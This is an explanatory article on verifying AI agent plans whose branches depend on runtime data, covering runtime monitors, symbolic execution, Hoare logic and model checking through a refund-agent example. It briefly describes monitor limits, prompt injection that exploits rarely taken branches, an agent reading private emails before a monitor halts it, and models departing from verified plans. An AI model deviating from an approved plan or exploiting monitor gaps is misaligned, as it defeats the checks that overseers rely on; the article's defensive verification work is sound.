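# Verifying agent plans whose branches depend on data known only at runtime

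## What a conditional plan is and what it means for one to be safe

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling outside functions, or tools. One tool might read a customer's record and another might send an email or move money. Most tasks take several tool calls, and the right later step often depends on what an earlier call returned. For example, a shop will want to treat a refund of 40 differently from a refund of 4,000.

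Some of these actions are hard to undo, so the people who run agents set rules for them, such as "ask for approval before any large refund". Plan verification means trying to establish, before the agent acts, that it will follow these rules. But the data that determines whether it will follow them does not exist yet. A verifier, the program that does this checking, has to reach a verdict on a plan that contains "if the order is above 500" without an order to check.

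### Deciding step by step, or committing to a plan

Many agents decide one step at a time. In the common version, ReAct (short for "reason and act"), the language model writes down a thought about what to do next, calls a tool, reads the result and starts again. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes the loop as highly adaptive, since the agent can change course after any unexpected result. But a verifier has no plan to check before the first call, because only the model, its instructions and its list of tools exist at that point. The verifier could instead check everything the agent might do, but that includes roughly any call to any tool it has, so every agent with a refund tool would fail.

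The alternative is to write the plan first and then carry it out. In the simplest case, the plan is a fixed list of calls. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to send the day's schedule to a boss. The agent plans one call to read the calendar and another to send the email, and nothing it reads in the calendar can add a third call. Both people and programs can inspect such a plan. *Osprey* (2025), a framework for agents in safety-critical control systems, produces the complete plan before any tool call, so operators at a particle accelerator can edit or reject it before anything on the machine changes.

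However, a fixed list cannot react to anything. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names brittleness as the drawback of planning first. If an early step fails, the rest of the plan may be worthless and the agent has to plan again. A conditional plan is a partial remedy. Its "if" steps commit the agent to a response for each result that the plan's author foresaw, but they don't cover results that nobody foresaw. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) contrasts agents that fix their actions before any interaction with agents that update their decisions from feedback. A conditional plan is between the two, because the agent fixes its rule for choosing in advance and makes the choice at runtime.

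Apparently, only a minority of agents work this way. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and notes that most deployed agents still generate their steps as they go. Checking in advance is therefore an option mainly for well-defined tasks with a known set of tools, such as refunds.

### The refund plan

Consider an agent that handles refund requests for a shop. Its plan has three conditional steps:

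```
order = get_order(id)
if order.amount > 500:
    request_approval(order)
if order.damaged:
    log_damage(order)
if order.amount > 500:
    refund_large(order)
else:
    refund_small(order)
```

The shop's single policy is that the agent may call `refund_large` only after calling `request_approval`. The basic vocabulary is easiest to learn from this example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
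| Plan | a program or graph of steps that an agent commits to before acting | the nine lines above |
| Runtime data | values that become known only while the plan runs, such as tool results | the amount that `get_order` returns |
| Guard | the condition on runtime data that decides whether the agent takes a branch | `order.amount > 500` |
| Branch | one of the alternative continuations at a conditional step | going on to `refund_small` |
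| Path | one route through the plan from start to end, whether or not any data could produce it | approval, no damage log, small refund |
| Run | one actual execution, with its tool calls, arguments and results in order | `get_order` on order 17 returns 80, undamaged; `refund_small` on order 17 returns "paid" |
| Reachable | describes a step or branch that some possible runtime data would lead to | `log_damage`, since some orders arrive damaged |
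| Policy | a rule that every run must obey | no `refund_large` before `request_approval` |

A policy can be an English sentence, but a verifier needs something more exact. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, treat a run as a sequence of triples, each holding a tool, its arguments and its result, and write policies as logical formulas over such sequences. In their notation the refund policy comes out as

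∀c : refund_large. ∃c′ : request_approval. c′ ≺ c

that is, for every call c to `refund_large` there is a call c′ to `request_approval` that comes earlier. Their own example, from an airline, demands more. Before an agent cancels a reservation it must have checked that the passenger has flown none of the flights, the check must concern the same reservation, and it must have come back true. The refund policy has no clause of that last kind. If the manager answers "no" and the agent pays anyway, the run still obeys the policy, and the plan above does in fact ignore the answer. A real shop would presumably want the stricter rule. Verification settles only whether the plan obeys the rule that somebody wrote down.

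### Every run that some data could produce

A plan is safe if it obeys the policy on all runtime data that could occur. Let D be the set of all such data, and let run(P, d) be the run of plan P on data d. Then P is safe for a policy φ when run(P, d) obeys φ for every d in D. One reachable branch that breaks the policy makes the whole plan unsafe, however rare the data that leads to it.

D is enormous even for the refund plan, because it contains every possible amount, with and without damage, but a verifier doesn't have to check the orders one at a time. *PathFuzzing* (2025), a paper on program testing, states that each input follows exactly one path, while a path may have many inputs, one or none. The orders therefore fall into groups, one per path. The refund policy concerns only which tools the agent calls and in what order, so all runs along the same path get the same verdict, and there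 are only a handful of paths to check.

With three two-way conditional steps there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths on paper. (The doubling continues with each further step of this kind, and thirty of them give more than a billion paths.) All eight begin with `get_order`:

| Path | First guard: amount > 500 | Second guard: damaged | Third guard: amount > 500 | Calls after `get_order` | Can real data produce it? | Obeys the policy? |
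|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | `request_approval`, `log_damage`, `refund_large` | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | `request_approval`, `refund_large` | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no | `log_damage`, `refund_small` | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | `refund_small` | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | `request_approval`, `log_damage`, `refund_small` | no | yes |
| 6 | yes | no | no | `request_approval`, `refund_small` | no | yes |
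| 7 | no | yes | yes | `log_damage`, `refund_large` | no | **no** |
| 8 | no | no | yes | `refund_large` | no | **no** |

Paths 5 to 8 would need an amount that is above 500 at one test and not above 500 at the other. No order has such an amount, so only the first four paths can become runs. All four obey the policy, so the plan is safe. Two of the impossible paths are harmless anyway, but paths 7 and 8 look like what the policy forbids, a large refund without approval.

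A verifier that ignored what the guards mean would treat all eight paths as possible and report a violation on path 7 or 8, which would be a false alarm. Such a verifier will not miss a real violation, but it rejects a good plan. Impossible paths are common in conventional programs. Pathade and Khedker (2022), in *Computing Maximum Fixed Point Solutions over Feasible Paths in Data Flow Analyses*, examined 30 of them and found that on average 60% of the functions in a program had at least one path that no execution could follow. When they excluded the impossible paths they could identify, warnings about possibly uninitialised variables fell by 18.5% on average, but the geometric mean was only 3%, which suggests that a few programs account for most of the reduction. These rates are not a guide to agent plans, which are much shorter, but they do show that repeated and overlapping conditions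 are common in code.

Only four of the eight paths are possible because the first and third guards apply the same arithmetic to the same stored number. If the plan called `get_order` again just before the third guard, a colleague could correct the amount from 450 to 520 between the two reads. The plan would then follow path 8 and issue a large refund without approval. The guards could also disagree if a language model evaluated them. Barke and Murali (2026) warn in *Agents as Software* that a fallible model may decide a condition in an agent system, such as whether food is rotten. If both guards read "the order is large" and a model judged each one separately, it could answer differently the second time, and all eight paths would be possible.

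Reachability must also be checked for a step together with the steps before it. Every step of the refund plan is reachable, including `refund_large`, but the policy forbids reaching `refund_large` without an earlier `request_approval`, and no path through the plan does that. Barke and Murali make the same point with their own refund workflow. Even if a call to issue a refund has a valid order number and a valid amount, it should not be reachable until the agent has established that the order exists, that the returned item has arrived and that the shop allows the amount. They write that such a check warns the user that "the configuration permits a bad execution", which can be true before any execution has gone wrong.

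### Safety properties and liveness properties

The refund policy is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. A finite part of a run is enough to show a violation, because once the agent calls `refund_large` without an earlier approval request, no later call can repair the run. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "every customer who asks eventually gets a refund". No unfinished run can violate that property, because the refund may still come.

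Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, offer a pair of examples from a security operations centre, where analysts respond to alerts about possible attacks:

Always(isolated(host) ⇒ IR_approval(host, isolation))

Always(open(ticket) ⇒ Eventually(closed(ticket)))

The first formula is a safety property that forbids the agent from isolating a computer unless the incident response (IR) team has approved. The second is a liveness property that requires every open ticket to close eventually. Adding a deadline turns the second into a safety property. "The ticket must close within an hour" is a safety property because seeing the ticket still open after an hour is enough to show a violation.

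An agent that does nothing obeys the refund policy perfectly, so being safe in this sense doesn't make an agent useful. He and colleagues therefore score whether the agent achieved what the user wanted separately from whether the run obeyed the specifications. The refund plan does well on both. Each of its four possible paths ends in a refund, provided that every tool call returns.

### Checking in advance and monitoring at runtime

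A verifier examines the plan before the first tool call. A runtime monitor checks each proposed tool call during execution and can block it. Suppose the author of the refund plan left out the first conditional step and with it the call to `request_approval`. A verifier rejects this plan and can identify the path that breaks the policy, `get_order` followed by `refund_large`. A monitor lets the plan run, and small refunds may go through for weeks before an order for 620 arrives. The monitor then blocks `refund_large`, so no money is sent, but the plan gives the agent no next step and the customer is left waiting.

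Nikolaou and colleagues argue that relying on runtime checks can waste work. In their example, the agent analyses an alert at length, confirms it and only then tries to isolate the computer. If the plan lacks an approval step, a runtime check detects this only at the end, after the agent has already used time and model calls on the analysis.

Meijer (2025), in *Guardians of the Agents*, goes further and calls monitoring a reactive safeguard that cannot guarantee all possible paths are safe and may step in only after partial damage. In Meijer's example, an agent has already read a user's private emails by the time the monitor stops it from forwarding them. Meijer is right about the earlier steps, but the summary that runtime monitoring detects violations after they occur seems too strong. He and colleagues built a monitor that evaluates each proposed call before it executes, and such a monitor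 does prevent the forbidden refund.

Dantas and colleagues note that a monitor checking one action cannot account for actions the agent has not generated yet. This limitation affects liveness properties most. One rule in the tests by He and colleagues required the agent to read a file back after writing it. A filter on individual calls could block a write that lacked a preceding read, but it could not ensure that the later read would happen. A verifier could confirm that every successful path through the plan included that later read.

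A monitor, by contrast, works with the actual order. It never raises an alarm over path 7 or 8, since no run follows them, and it works equally well for agents that have no plan. It also checks what the agent actually does. He and colleagues keep their monitor on even for fully verified plans, because the language model carrying out a plan may depart from it. Meijer, despite the criticism, also recommends combining the two approaches, and cites the programming platforms Java and .NET, which verify code before running it and still check every array index at runtime. A monitor will never need to block an agent that follows the refund plan, but if the agent skips the approval request on an order for 620, only the monitor can stop the refund.

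## 1976–1981: Reasoning about every run at once

Calling a whole plan unsafe because of one bad branch can look excessive. If only one refund in a thousand goes out unapproved, a shop might reasonably prefer the faulty plan to no plan.

A verifier runs before there are any orders, so there is no way to tell in advance how often the agent will take a branch. Last year's orders would give an estimate, but an attacker can make it worthless. If customers discover that claims marked "damaged" skip the approval step, such claims will soon stop being rare. Nikolaou and colleagues designed their verifier with such attacks in mind, specifically prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in the data that an agent reads. (Attackers can also use a guard to extract information, a problem that researchers have studied in ordinary programs since the 1970s.) Even a single bad run may be unacceptable.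 They point out that the effects of many tool calls are hard or impossible to reverse, and they therefore require that every possible execution of a plan satisfy every policy.

### Why testing is not enough

The usual alternative is to test the plan on examples. Suppose one order in 1,000 leads to a faulty branch. If the shop tests 1,000 orders chosen independently at random, the probability that every test misses the fault is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The shop would need 2,995 tests to bring this below 5%. If it stops at 1,000 and then processes 100,000 orders, it should expect about 100 of them to take the faulty branch. If only one order in a million led to that branch, 1,000 tests would miss the fault 99.9% of the time.

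A tester who reads the plan can choose better examples, such as orders of 500 and 501. But King (1976) observed in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* that correct results on a sample leave all other inputs in doubt. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, described programmers who try a reasonable variety of cases and then believe that the program will always work. He listed a lost spacecraft, a crashed aeroplane and a world war among the possible consequences of an error.

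### Rare branches and impossible branches

One objection is that a verifier this strict will reject useful plans. How much this matters depends on whether the branch that caused the rejection is rare or impossible.

If it is rare but reachable, the verifier has found a real violation. A shop that doesn't mind a few unapproved refunds should write that into its policy, perhaps by raising the limit. Otherwise the author can usually repair the plan by adding a check that stops it. Take the version of the refund plan that reads the order a second time, so that the amount may have risen from 450 to 520 since the first test. Let `asked` be a variable that the plan sets to true when it calls `request_approval`. The repair goes just before the third conditional step:

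```
order = get_order(id)
if order.amount > 500 and not asked:
    stop("approval missing")
```

Every order that the old plan handled correctly still gets its refund, and the order whose amount rose to 520 now ends without a payment. He and colleagues include such endings in their plan language, where a plan finishes in an "accepting" state if the task is done or a "halting" state if it cannot safely continue. Their sample plan for cancelling an airline reservation halts if the booking is more than 24 hours old. The plan doesn't check whether the passenger has already flown, so the verifier rejects it before any tool call and the language model has to repair it.

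Stopping leaves the customer waiting and doesn't remove any damage log the agent has already written. An author who foresees the case can do better by requesting approval at that point.

Impossible branches are harder to deal with, because no algorithm can identify all of them. Suppose a plan runs an arbitrary program and calls `refund_large` when the program finishes. The call is reachable exactly when the program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. Exact reachability is undecidable even for programs without loops. King considered guards that test whether a polynomial in whole-number inputs is at least zero. For any such polynomial p, the guard −p² ≥ 0 holds exactly when p = 0, so deciding whether its branch is reachable means deciding whether the equation p = 0 has a whole-number solution. A theorem completed in 1970 shows that no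 algorithm can decide this for every polynomial equation.

A verifier is sound if it never passes an unsafe plan, and complete if it passes every safe one. For general programs, no verifier that always finishes can be both. When safety matters, designers usually keep soundness and give up completeness. The verifier then works on an over-approximation, a model that includes every possible run and perhaps some impossible ones. If no run in the model breaks the policy, no real run does either. If a run in the model does break the policy, it may be a false alarm, like paths 7 and 8 of the refund plan when a verifier ignores what the guards mean.

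A similar check can also prevent false alarms. In the original refund plan, the author could test `asked` inside the branch for large orders, directly before the call to `refund_large`, and stop the plan if `asked` is false. This check would never stop an order, but it would let even a verifier that ignored the amounts prove that the plan cannot reach `refund_large` unless `asked` is true. The author has to write a few extra lines of code to make up for the verifier's imprecision, which seems reasonable.

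A program can determine exactly which paths of the refund plan are possible, because the plan has no loops and only compares a number with 500. Many short plans are easy to analyze exactly, even though undecidability rules out a method that works for all plans.

### Symbolic execution

King's method, symbolic execution, does this for the refund plan. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a technique from the mid-1970s for testing whether software can violate given properties. King worked at IBM, where a group had begun building a system called EFFIGY in 1973. Robert Boyer, Bernard Elspas and Karl Levitt published a similar system, SELECT, in 1975.

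Ordinary execution needs actual data. Symbolic execution instead uses a symbol for each unknown value and computes with the symbols as in algebra. It also keeps a path condition, a formula that records what the inputs must satisfy for the run to reach the current point. The path condition starts as "true". At a guard q, the system uses a theorem prover to check whether the path condition implies q or implies not-q. If it implies one of them, all data that reaches the guard takes the same branch, and the analysis follows it. If it implies neither, some data goes each way, so the analysis splits in two, adding q to the path condition of one copy and not-q to that of the other.

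In the refund plan, let `get_order` return an unknown amount α and an unknown yes-or-no value β for damage.

| After | Path conditions | Number of analyses |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | true | 1 |
| First guard, α > 500 | α > 500; α ≤ 500 | 2 |
| Second guard, β | α > 500 ∧ β; α > 500 ∧ ¬β; α ≤ 500 ∧ β; α ≤ 500 ∧ ¬β | 4 |
| Third guard, α > 500 | unchanged | 4 |

The analysis doesn't split at the third guard, because each of the four path conditions already determines whether α is above 500. Path 7 would need α ≤ 500 ∧ β ∧ α > 500, which is a contradiction. Many later tools split first, then use a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, to check whether each new path condition is possible. They drop the contradictory ones, with the same result. The four remaining analyses are the four possible paths, and both paths that reach `refund_large` call `request_approval`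 first.

If the plan reads the order again before the third guard, the second reading gets its own symbol, α′, because it may differ from α. The path conditions don't constrain α′, so each of the four analyses splits in two, giving eight paths. Two of them contain α ≤ 500 ∧ α′ > 500 and lead to a large refund without approval. A solver can supply values that satisfy these conditions, such as α = 450 and α′ = 520, which gives the author a concrete order to test.

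One symbolic path can stand for a huge number of ordinary tests. King tried EFFIGY on a binary search, which looks for a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. Eleven paths covered every possible list of five numbers. King also noted that if a program has a finite number of paths and a precise definition of correct behavior, following every path amounts to a proof. The refund plan meets both conditions, so the four analyses prove that it is safe.

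Most programs don't meet the first condition. If the number of times a loop runs depends on the input, the analysis splits on every iteration without end, so King regarded the method as basically a form of testing. Even without loops, the number of paths can double at each guard, and later work on merging paths was partly a response to this.

The theorem prover also limits the analysis. If it fails to prove that a path condition is contradictory, the analysis follows a path that no real run could take. This can cause a false alarm but not a missed violation, as long as the system drops a path only after proving it impossible. King reported in 1976 that practical use of EFFIGY was still quite limited. According to Gurfinkel's lecture slides *Symbolic Execution* (2020), much better solvers made the classic algorithms viable and led to a boom in the 2000s.

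### Hoare's rule for conditionals

Symbolic execution follows each path to its end. In Hoare's approach, one proves something about each conditional step and then puts the proofs together. Hoare built on work by Robert Floyd, who had attached logical statements to the arrows of flowcharts, and applied the idea to program text. In today's notation,

{P} S {Q}

means that if P is true before program S starts, Q is true when S finishes. Hoare's 1969 paper gave rules for assignments, sequences and loops, but none for conditionals. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, trace a rule for "if-then" to Peter Lauer's work of 1971, which Hoare used in the same year. They give the version now common for "if-then-else":

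From {P ∧ B} S₁ {Q} and {P ∧ ¬B} S₂ {Q}, conclude {P} if B then S₁ else S₂ {Q}.

Both branches must establish the same result Q. The first may assume that the guard B is true, and the second may assume that it is false. This rule of logic requires every branch to pass, regardless of how likely B is.

For the refund plan, a suitable Q is "if the amount is above 500, then `asked` is true". The proof takes the three conditional steps in order:

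1. If the amount is above 500, the plan calls `request_approval`, which makes `asked` true, so Q holds. If the amount is 500 or less, the plan does nothing and Q holds trivially, because it concerns only larger amounts.
2. `log_damage` changes neither the amount nor `asked`. Q was true before this step and is still true after it, whether or not the order was damaged.
3. The plan calls `refund_large` only if the amount is above 500. Together with Q, this means that `asked` is true, as the policy requires. `refund_small` needs no approval.

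The proof required six small checks, two for each conditional step. A plan with thirty such steps would need sixty checks, although it would have more than a billion paths on paper. If the plan reads the order again before step 3, the proof fails where it should, because Q was about the old amount.

However, somebody has to come up with Q. The simpler statement "`asked` is true" doesn't work, because the branch for small orders never makes it true. Q is easy to find for the refund plan, but Hoare conceded that proving programs would be difficult "even for programmers of high caliber".

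Apt and Olderog also explain that Hoare's rules are sound, meaning that anything proved with them is true if the arithmetic facts used in the proof are true. But {P} S {Q} covers only runs that finish, so an endless loop satisfies it whatever Q is. The rules are also incomplete. For example, they cannot prove that x is not 1 after x := 0, because none of them yields the fact that 0 differs from 1. One can add axioms for arithmetic, but no list of axioms that a program could work through yields every truth of arithmetic. Stephen Cook showed in the 1970s that the rules are complete if the prover may use any true fact of arithmetic and can express the intermediate statements the proof needs. The incompleteness therefore comes from arithmetic and not from how the rules treat branches.

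### Model checking

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson argued in a 1981 workshop paper, quoted in Clarke (2006), *The Birth of Model Checking*, that constructing proofs is tedious and, for systems with finitely many states, unnecessary. A computer can search all the states instead. The paper appeared in print as Clarke and Emerson (1982), *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*. Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, working independently in France, published essentially the same method in Queille and Sifakis (1982), *Specification and verification of concurrent systems in CESAR*.

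The method needs a transition system, a model made of states and the possible moves between them. A state of the refund plan could record the agent's position in the plan, whether the amount is above 500, whether the order is damaged, and whether `asked` is true. The state can leave out the exact amount because the plan only compares it with 500. Every state must have at least one move, so each final state gets a move back to itself.

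Clarke and Emerson wrote requirements in computation tree logic, or CTL. Its operators combine a letter for how many paths must meet a condition (A for all, E for at least one) with a letter for when they must meet it (G for always, F for at some point).

| Formula | Meaning | Example from the refund plan |
|---|---|---|
| AG f | f holds in every state on every path | AG(calling `refund_large` ⇒ `asked`) is the policy |
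| AF f | every path reaches a state where f holds | AF(refunded) means that every order ends in a refund |
| EF f | at least one path reaches a state where f holds | EF(calling `refund_large`) means that a large refund is possible |

AG suits safety properties, and AF is the basic form of a liveness property. If the earlier repair can stop an order, AG(policy) is true but AF(refunded) is false, because the policy holds throughout every run but at least one run never reaches a refund.

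Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, a paper from 1986, set out the checking algorithm in detail. It labels each state with the parts of the formula that are true there, starting with the shortest parts. For AG it uses the fact that "f always holds" is the same as "no path reaches a state where f fails", or AG f = ¬EF ¬f. With the refund policy it goes as follows:

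1. Label as bad every state in which the agent is about to call `refund_large` and `asked` is false.
2. Label every state that has a move into a labelled state.
3. Repeat step 2 until no new state gets a label. A violation is still possible from each labelled state, and the policy holds from all the others.
4. Pass the plan if the start state has no label.

The search works backwards from the bad states, which can be reached in one move only from the third guard, with a large amount and no approval request. Those third-guard states can be reached in one move only from the second guard or from `log_damage`, again with a large amount and no request. The search ends there because the first guard sends every large order to `request_approval`. The start state has no label, so the plan is safe.

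If the model left out the amount, each guard could be true or false, and the search would continue back through the first guard to the start. The plan would fail the check, with path 7 or 8 as the supposed violation. The algorithm's answer is exact for the model, so any false alarms come from what the model leaves out.

AF needs a stricter version of step 2, in which a state gets a label only when all its moves lead to labelled states. Suppose the plan repeats `get_order` until the shop's database answers. Symbolic execution would add a branch for every failed attempt and never finish. In the transition system, the repetition is a single move from a state back to itself. The policy check ends as before, but AF(refunded) now fails, because the waiting state could get a label only if it already had one. This is correct, since the database might never answer.

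Most model checkers help a plan's author see why it fails by returning a counterexample, a path that shows how the requirement can fail. The first model checkers did not do this, and Michael Browne added the feature in 1984. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) report in *Model Checking* that some people use model checkers for this feature alone. Counterexamples are also useful for agents, and Nikolaou and colleagues return them to the language model so that it can repair its plan.

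All this requires a finite model that exists before the agent acts. In their review, Dantas and colleagues found no study that guarantees soundness before execution for plans an agent assembles as it goes. As a direction for research, they suggest verifying a template once and then checking that each new plan fits it.

The cost of the original algorithm grew with the square of the model's size. The 1986 version takes time proportional to

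length of the formula × (number of states + number of moves).

The refund plan has nine positions (the start, the end, and seven tool calls and guards) and three yes-or-no facts, so it has at most 9 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 states. `get_order` has four possible outcomes and every other step has one, which gives at most 96 moves. The policy has length 7 when written in basic operators, so checking it takes 7 × (72 + 96) = 1,176 elementary steps, up to a constant factor. In 1986, computers could check models with several hundred states in seconds, and Clarke, Emerson and Sistla thought the method was useful for models with up to a few thousand.

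The main difficulty is the number of states, which can double with each yes-or-no fact added to the model. Thirty more such facts could turn 72 states into about 77 billion. Clarke and others worked on this problem, known as state explosion, for decades afterward.

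## 1986–2003: Checking very large numbers of states

The model of the refund plan has only 72 states because it records just whether the amount is above 500. A person had to notice that nothing else about the amount matters. A literal translation of the plan would store the amount as a 32-bit number, which has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. With nine positions in the plan and yes-or-no facts for damage and `asked`, that makes 9 × 2³² × 2 × 2 states, or about 155 billion. Storing the customer's total spending as another 32-bit number would raise the total to about 6.6 × 10²⁰.

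Parallel steps increase the number of states further. Suppose that after a refund the agent does five things at the same time: it emails the customer, updates the stock list, enters the payment in the accounts, notifies the warehouse and closes the ticket. Model checkers usually treat parallel steps as happening one after another in an unknown order. Five steps have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, and ten have 3,628,800. The number of states grows more slowly, because a state depends only on which steps are done, but five steps still produce 32 states and ten produce 1,024.

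### Searching the plan and the policy together

Somebody also had to add the variable `asked` to the model by hand, and a different policy would need a different variable. The refund policy depends on whether the agent has already requested approval, and without `asked`, the state just before a call to `refund_large` is the same in either case.

Vardi and Wolper made this step systematic in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification* (1986). They convert any temporal logic formula into an automaton, a simple state machine that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula. The verifier then explores the program and the automaton together.

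For safety properties the automaton can be very simple. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, calls such machines security automata and gives an example with two states, for the policy that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in a state that permits everything. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to a state that has no move for sending a message, so it rejects any run that tries. A policy automaton works the same way but has an explicit error state, which it enters when a run breaks the policy. The one for the refund policy has three states:

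| Current policy state | After `request_approval` | After `refund_large` | After any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| not asked | asked | **error** | not asked |
| asked | asked | asked | asked |
| error | error | error | error |

The combination of plan and automaton is called their product. Each of its states is a pair of a plan position and a policy state, and every tool call in the plan also moves the automaton. The plan can break the policy only if a search from the start reaches a pair containing "error". The search always ends, because

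number of pairs ≤ plan positions × policy states.

For the refund plan, the bound is 9 × 3 = 27 pairs. Suppose the verifier ignores what the guards mean and lets each go either way. One branch of the first guard calls `request_approval` and reaches the second guard with "asked", and the other reaches it with "not asked". The damage step doesn't affect the policy state, so the search arrives at the same pairs at the third guard whether or not the agent logs damage, and it examines the rest of the plan only once. (Later work on merging does something similar with formulas.) In total, the search reaches 16 of the 27 pairs.

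Every path through the plan is a route through these pairs, so the search covers all paths without listing them. A plan with thirty steps like the damage step has more than a billion paths, but only 62 positions and so at most 186 pairs. If the verifier also tracks data, the bound is multiplied by the number of data values it distinguishes.

One of the 16 pairs contains "error", and the search reaches it along path 8, which is impossible. The product handles the number of paths, but it doesn't prevent false alarms.

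A shop with ten such policies should probably check them one at a time. Schneider notes that a combined automaton rejects a run exactly when at least one of the separate automata does. Ten automata with three states each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combined states, so a combined search may cover up to 9 × 59,049 = 531,441 pairs. Ten separate searches cover at most 270 pairs in total.

Schneider designed these automata for runtime monitors, but remarks that a program needs no monitor if an analysis has already proved that it obeys the policy. The same automaton can therefore be used for either monitoring or analysis. It can't express every policy, though, because it checks each run separately. Whether an agent's behavior reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have done if the secret had been different, so checking for such leaks requires comparing several runs.

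Vardi and Wolper's construction also covers liveness properties, which require automata that read infinite runs. *A Partial Approach to Model Checking* (Godefroid and Wolper, 1994) describes how the verifier builds an automaton for the negation of the requirement, combines it with the program and looks for a reachable cycle that the automaton accepts. For the plan that may repeat `get_order` forever, that cycle is the endless wait for the database. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula that expresses the requirement, but Godefroid and Wolper don't consider this much of a problem because these formulas are usually short.

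### Decision diagrams

The product still has billions of pairs if the model stores the amount as a 32-bit number. In *Symbolic model checking*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1990) handled such models by computing with whole sets of states.

They represented each set by a binary decision diagram, a data structure Randal Bryant had developed in 1986. It is a flowchart that asks yes-or-no questions about the bits of a state, always in the same order, and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". Identical parts of the flowchart appear only once. For example, the set of 32-bit amounts above 500 has 4,294,966,795 members, but 32 questions are enough to represent it. The diagram compares the amount with 500 one bit at a time, starting with the most significant, and each bit either settles the comparison or leads to the next bit.

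The search begins with the set of start states and repeatedly adds all states that are one move away. After two moves in the refund plan, the newest states fall into two groups, "about to call `request_approval`, amount above 500" and "at the second guard, amount at most 500", and the first group contains billions of amounts. The search finds every reachable state in seven rounds and stops when the eighth adds nothing. The verifier can detect immediately that the set has not changed because, for a fixed order of questions, every set has exactly one diagram.

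The order of the questions can enormously affect the diagram's size. Suppose the plan reads the amount twice and the verifier needs the set of states in which both readings agree. If the questions cover the first bit of each reading, then the second bit of each, and so on, the diagram needs 96 questions. If they cover all 32 bits of the first reading before any of the second, the diagram has to distinguish 4.3 billion possible first readings and becomes at least that large. Bryant proved that multiplication has no compact diagram whatever the order, so a guard such as "price times quantity is above 500" could be a problem if the numbers are large.

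The journal version, *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992), reports results for simple processor circuits that read numbers from four registers, combine them and write back the result. With 12-bit registers, a circuit had about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. The 1990 paper had already passed 10²⁰, while methods that stored states individually could then handle at most about 10⁸. Checking a circuit with 8-bit registers took about 22 minutes and used a diagram of 42,000 nodes.

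These counts are a poor measure of how hard a model is to check. Most of the states differed only in the contents of the registers, and the circuit treated each bit much the same, so the diagrams grew only in proportion to the number of bits. Burch and colleagues say that the method works well for certain useful cases but doesn't improve the worst case. A refund plan with 155 billion states is easy to check for the same reason, since nearly all of its states differ only in an amount that the plan compares with 500.

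### Partial-order reduction

A more direct remedy for parallel steps is to check only some of their orderings. Godefroid and Wolper call it "unarguably silly" to explore all n! orderings of n parallel events. Two steps are independent if the agent can take them in either order with the same result and neither makes the other possible or impossible. Swapping two neighbouring independent steps doesn't change the result, so if such swaps can turn one ordering into another, checking one of them is enough.

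Partial-order reduction applies this during the search. When several independent steps are possible, the verifier follows one and leaves the others for later. If the five steps after the refund are all independent, the full model has 32 states and 80 moves between them. The reduced search visits six states, from "none done" to "all done", and checks one ordering instead of 120.

However, the policy can make steps dependent. Suppose the shop forbids emailing the customer before the payment is in the accounts. The email and the accounts entry might not affect each other, but their order now decides whether the run obeys the policy. The verifier therefore has to check at least two orderings, one with each step first. Godefroid and Wolper treat the automaton for the requirement as one more parallel component. Both steps can move the automaton out of the same state, so they count as dependent.

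Their example is the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which five philosophers share forks with their neighbours. The full model has 2,163 states and 8,770 moves, and the reduced model has 72 states and 83 moves.

Liveness properties are harder to check with a reduced search. If two independent processes can both run forever, the search may always postpone the second and so miss the infinite runs in which both make progress. Godefroid and Wolper had to introduce a new type of automaton to solve this.

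The reduction doesn't help check the refund plan, which has no parallel steps. It is more useful for systems with many components running in parallel, such as spacecraft software.

### Bounded model checking

Decision diagrams can run out of memory. In 1999, Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, replaced them with a SAT solver, a solver for formulas whose unknowns are all yes-or-no values. (A 32-bit amount becomes 32 such values.) Let Start(s) mean that s is a start state, Move(s, t) that the plan can go from s to t in one move, and Bad(s) that s breaks the policy. The verifier chooses a bound k and gives the solver the formula

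Start(s₀) ∧ Move(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Move(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ)).

A solution to the formula describes a violation within k moves. The formula covers all paths up to length k, and the solver searches among them, whereas symbolic execution builds a separate path condition for each path.

For the refund plan that reads the order a second time before the third guard, the formula has no solution when k = 5. When k = 6, the solver can return the violation already described, in which the amount of an undamaged order rises from 450 to 520. Because the verifier raised the bound one move at a time, this counterexample is as short as possible, which makes it easier for the plan's author to read.

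If the solver finds nothing, the plan may still fail after more than k moves. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, explain when the search amounts to a proof. Every pair of finite model and requirement has a completeness threshold, a length such that if no counterexample exists up to it, none exists at all. For the original refund plan, k = 7 is enough, because no path has more than seven moves before the end. With loops, the threshold can be very large or hard to compute, so many users treat the method as a way to find errors.

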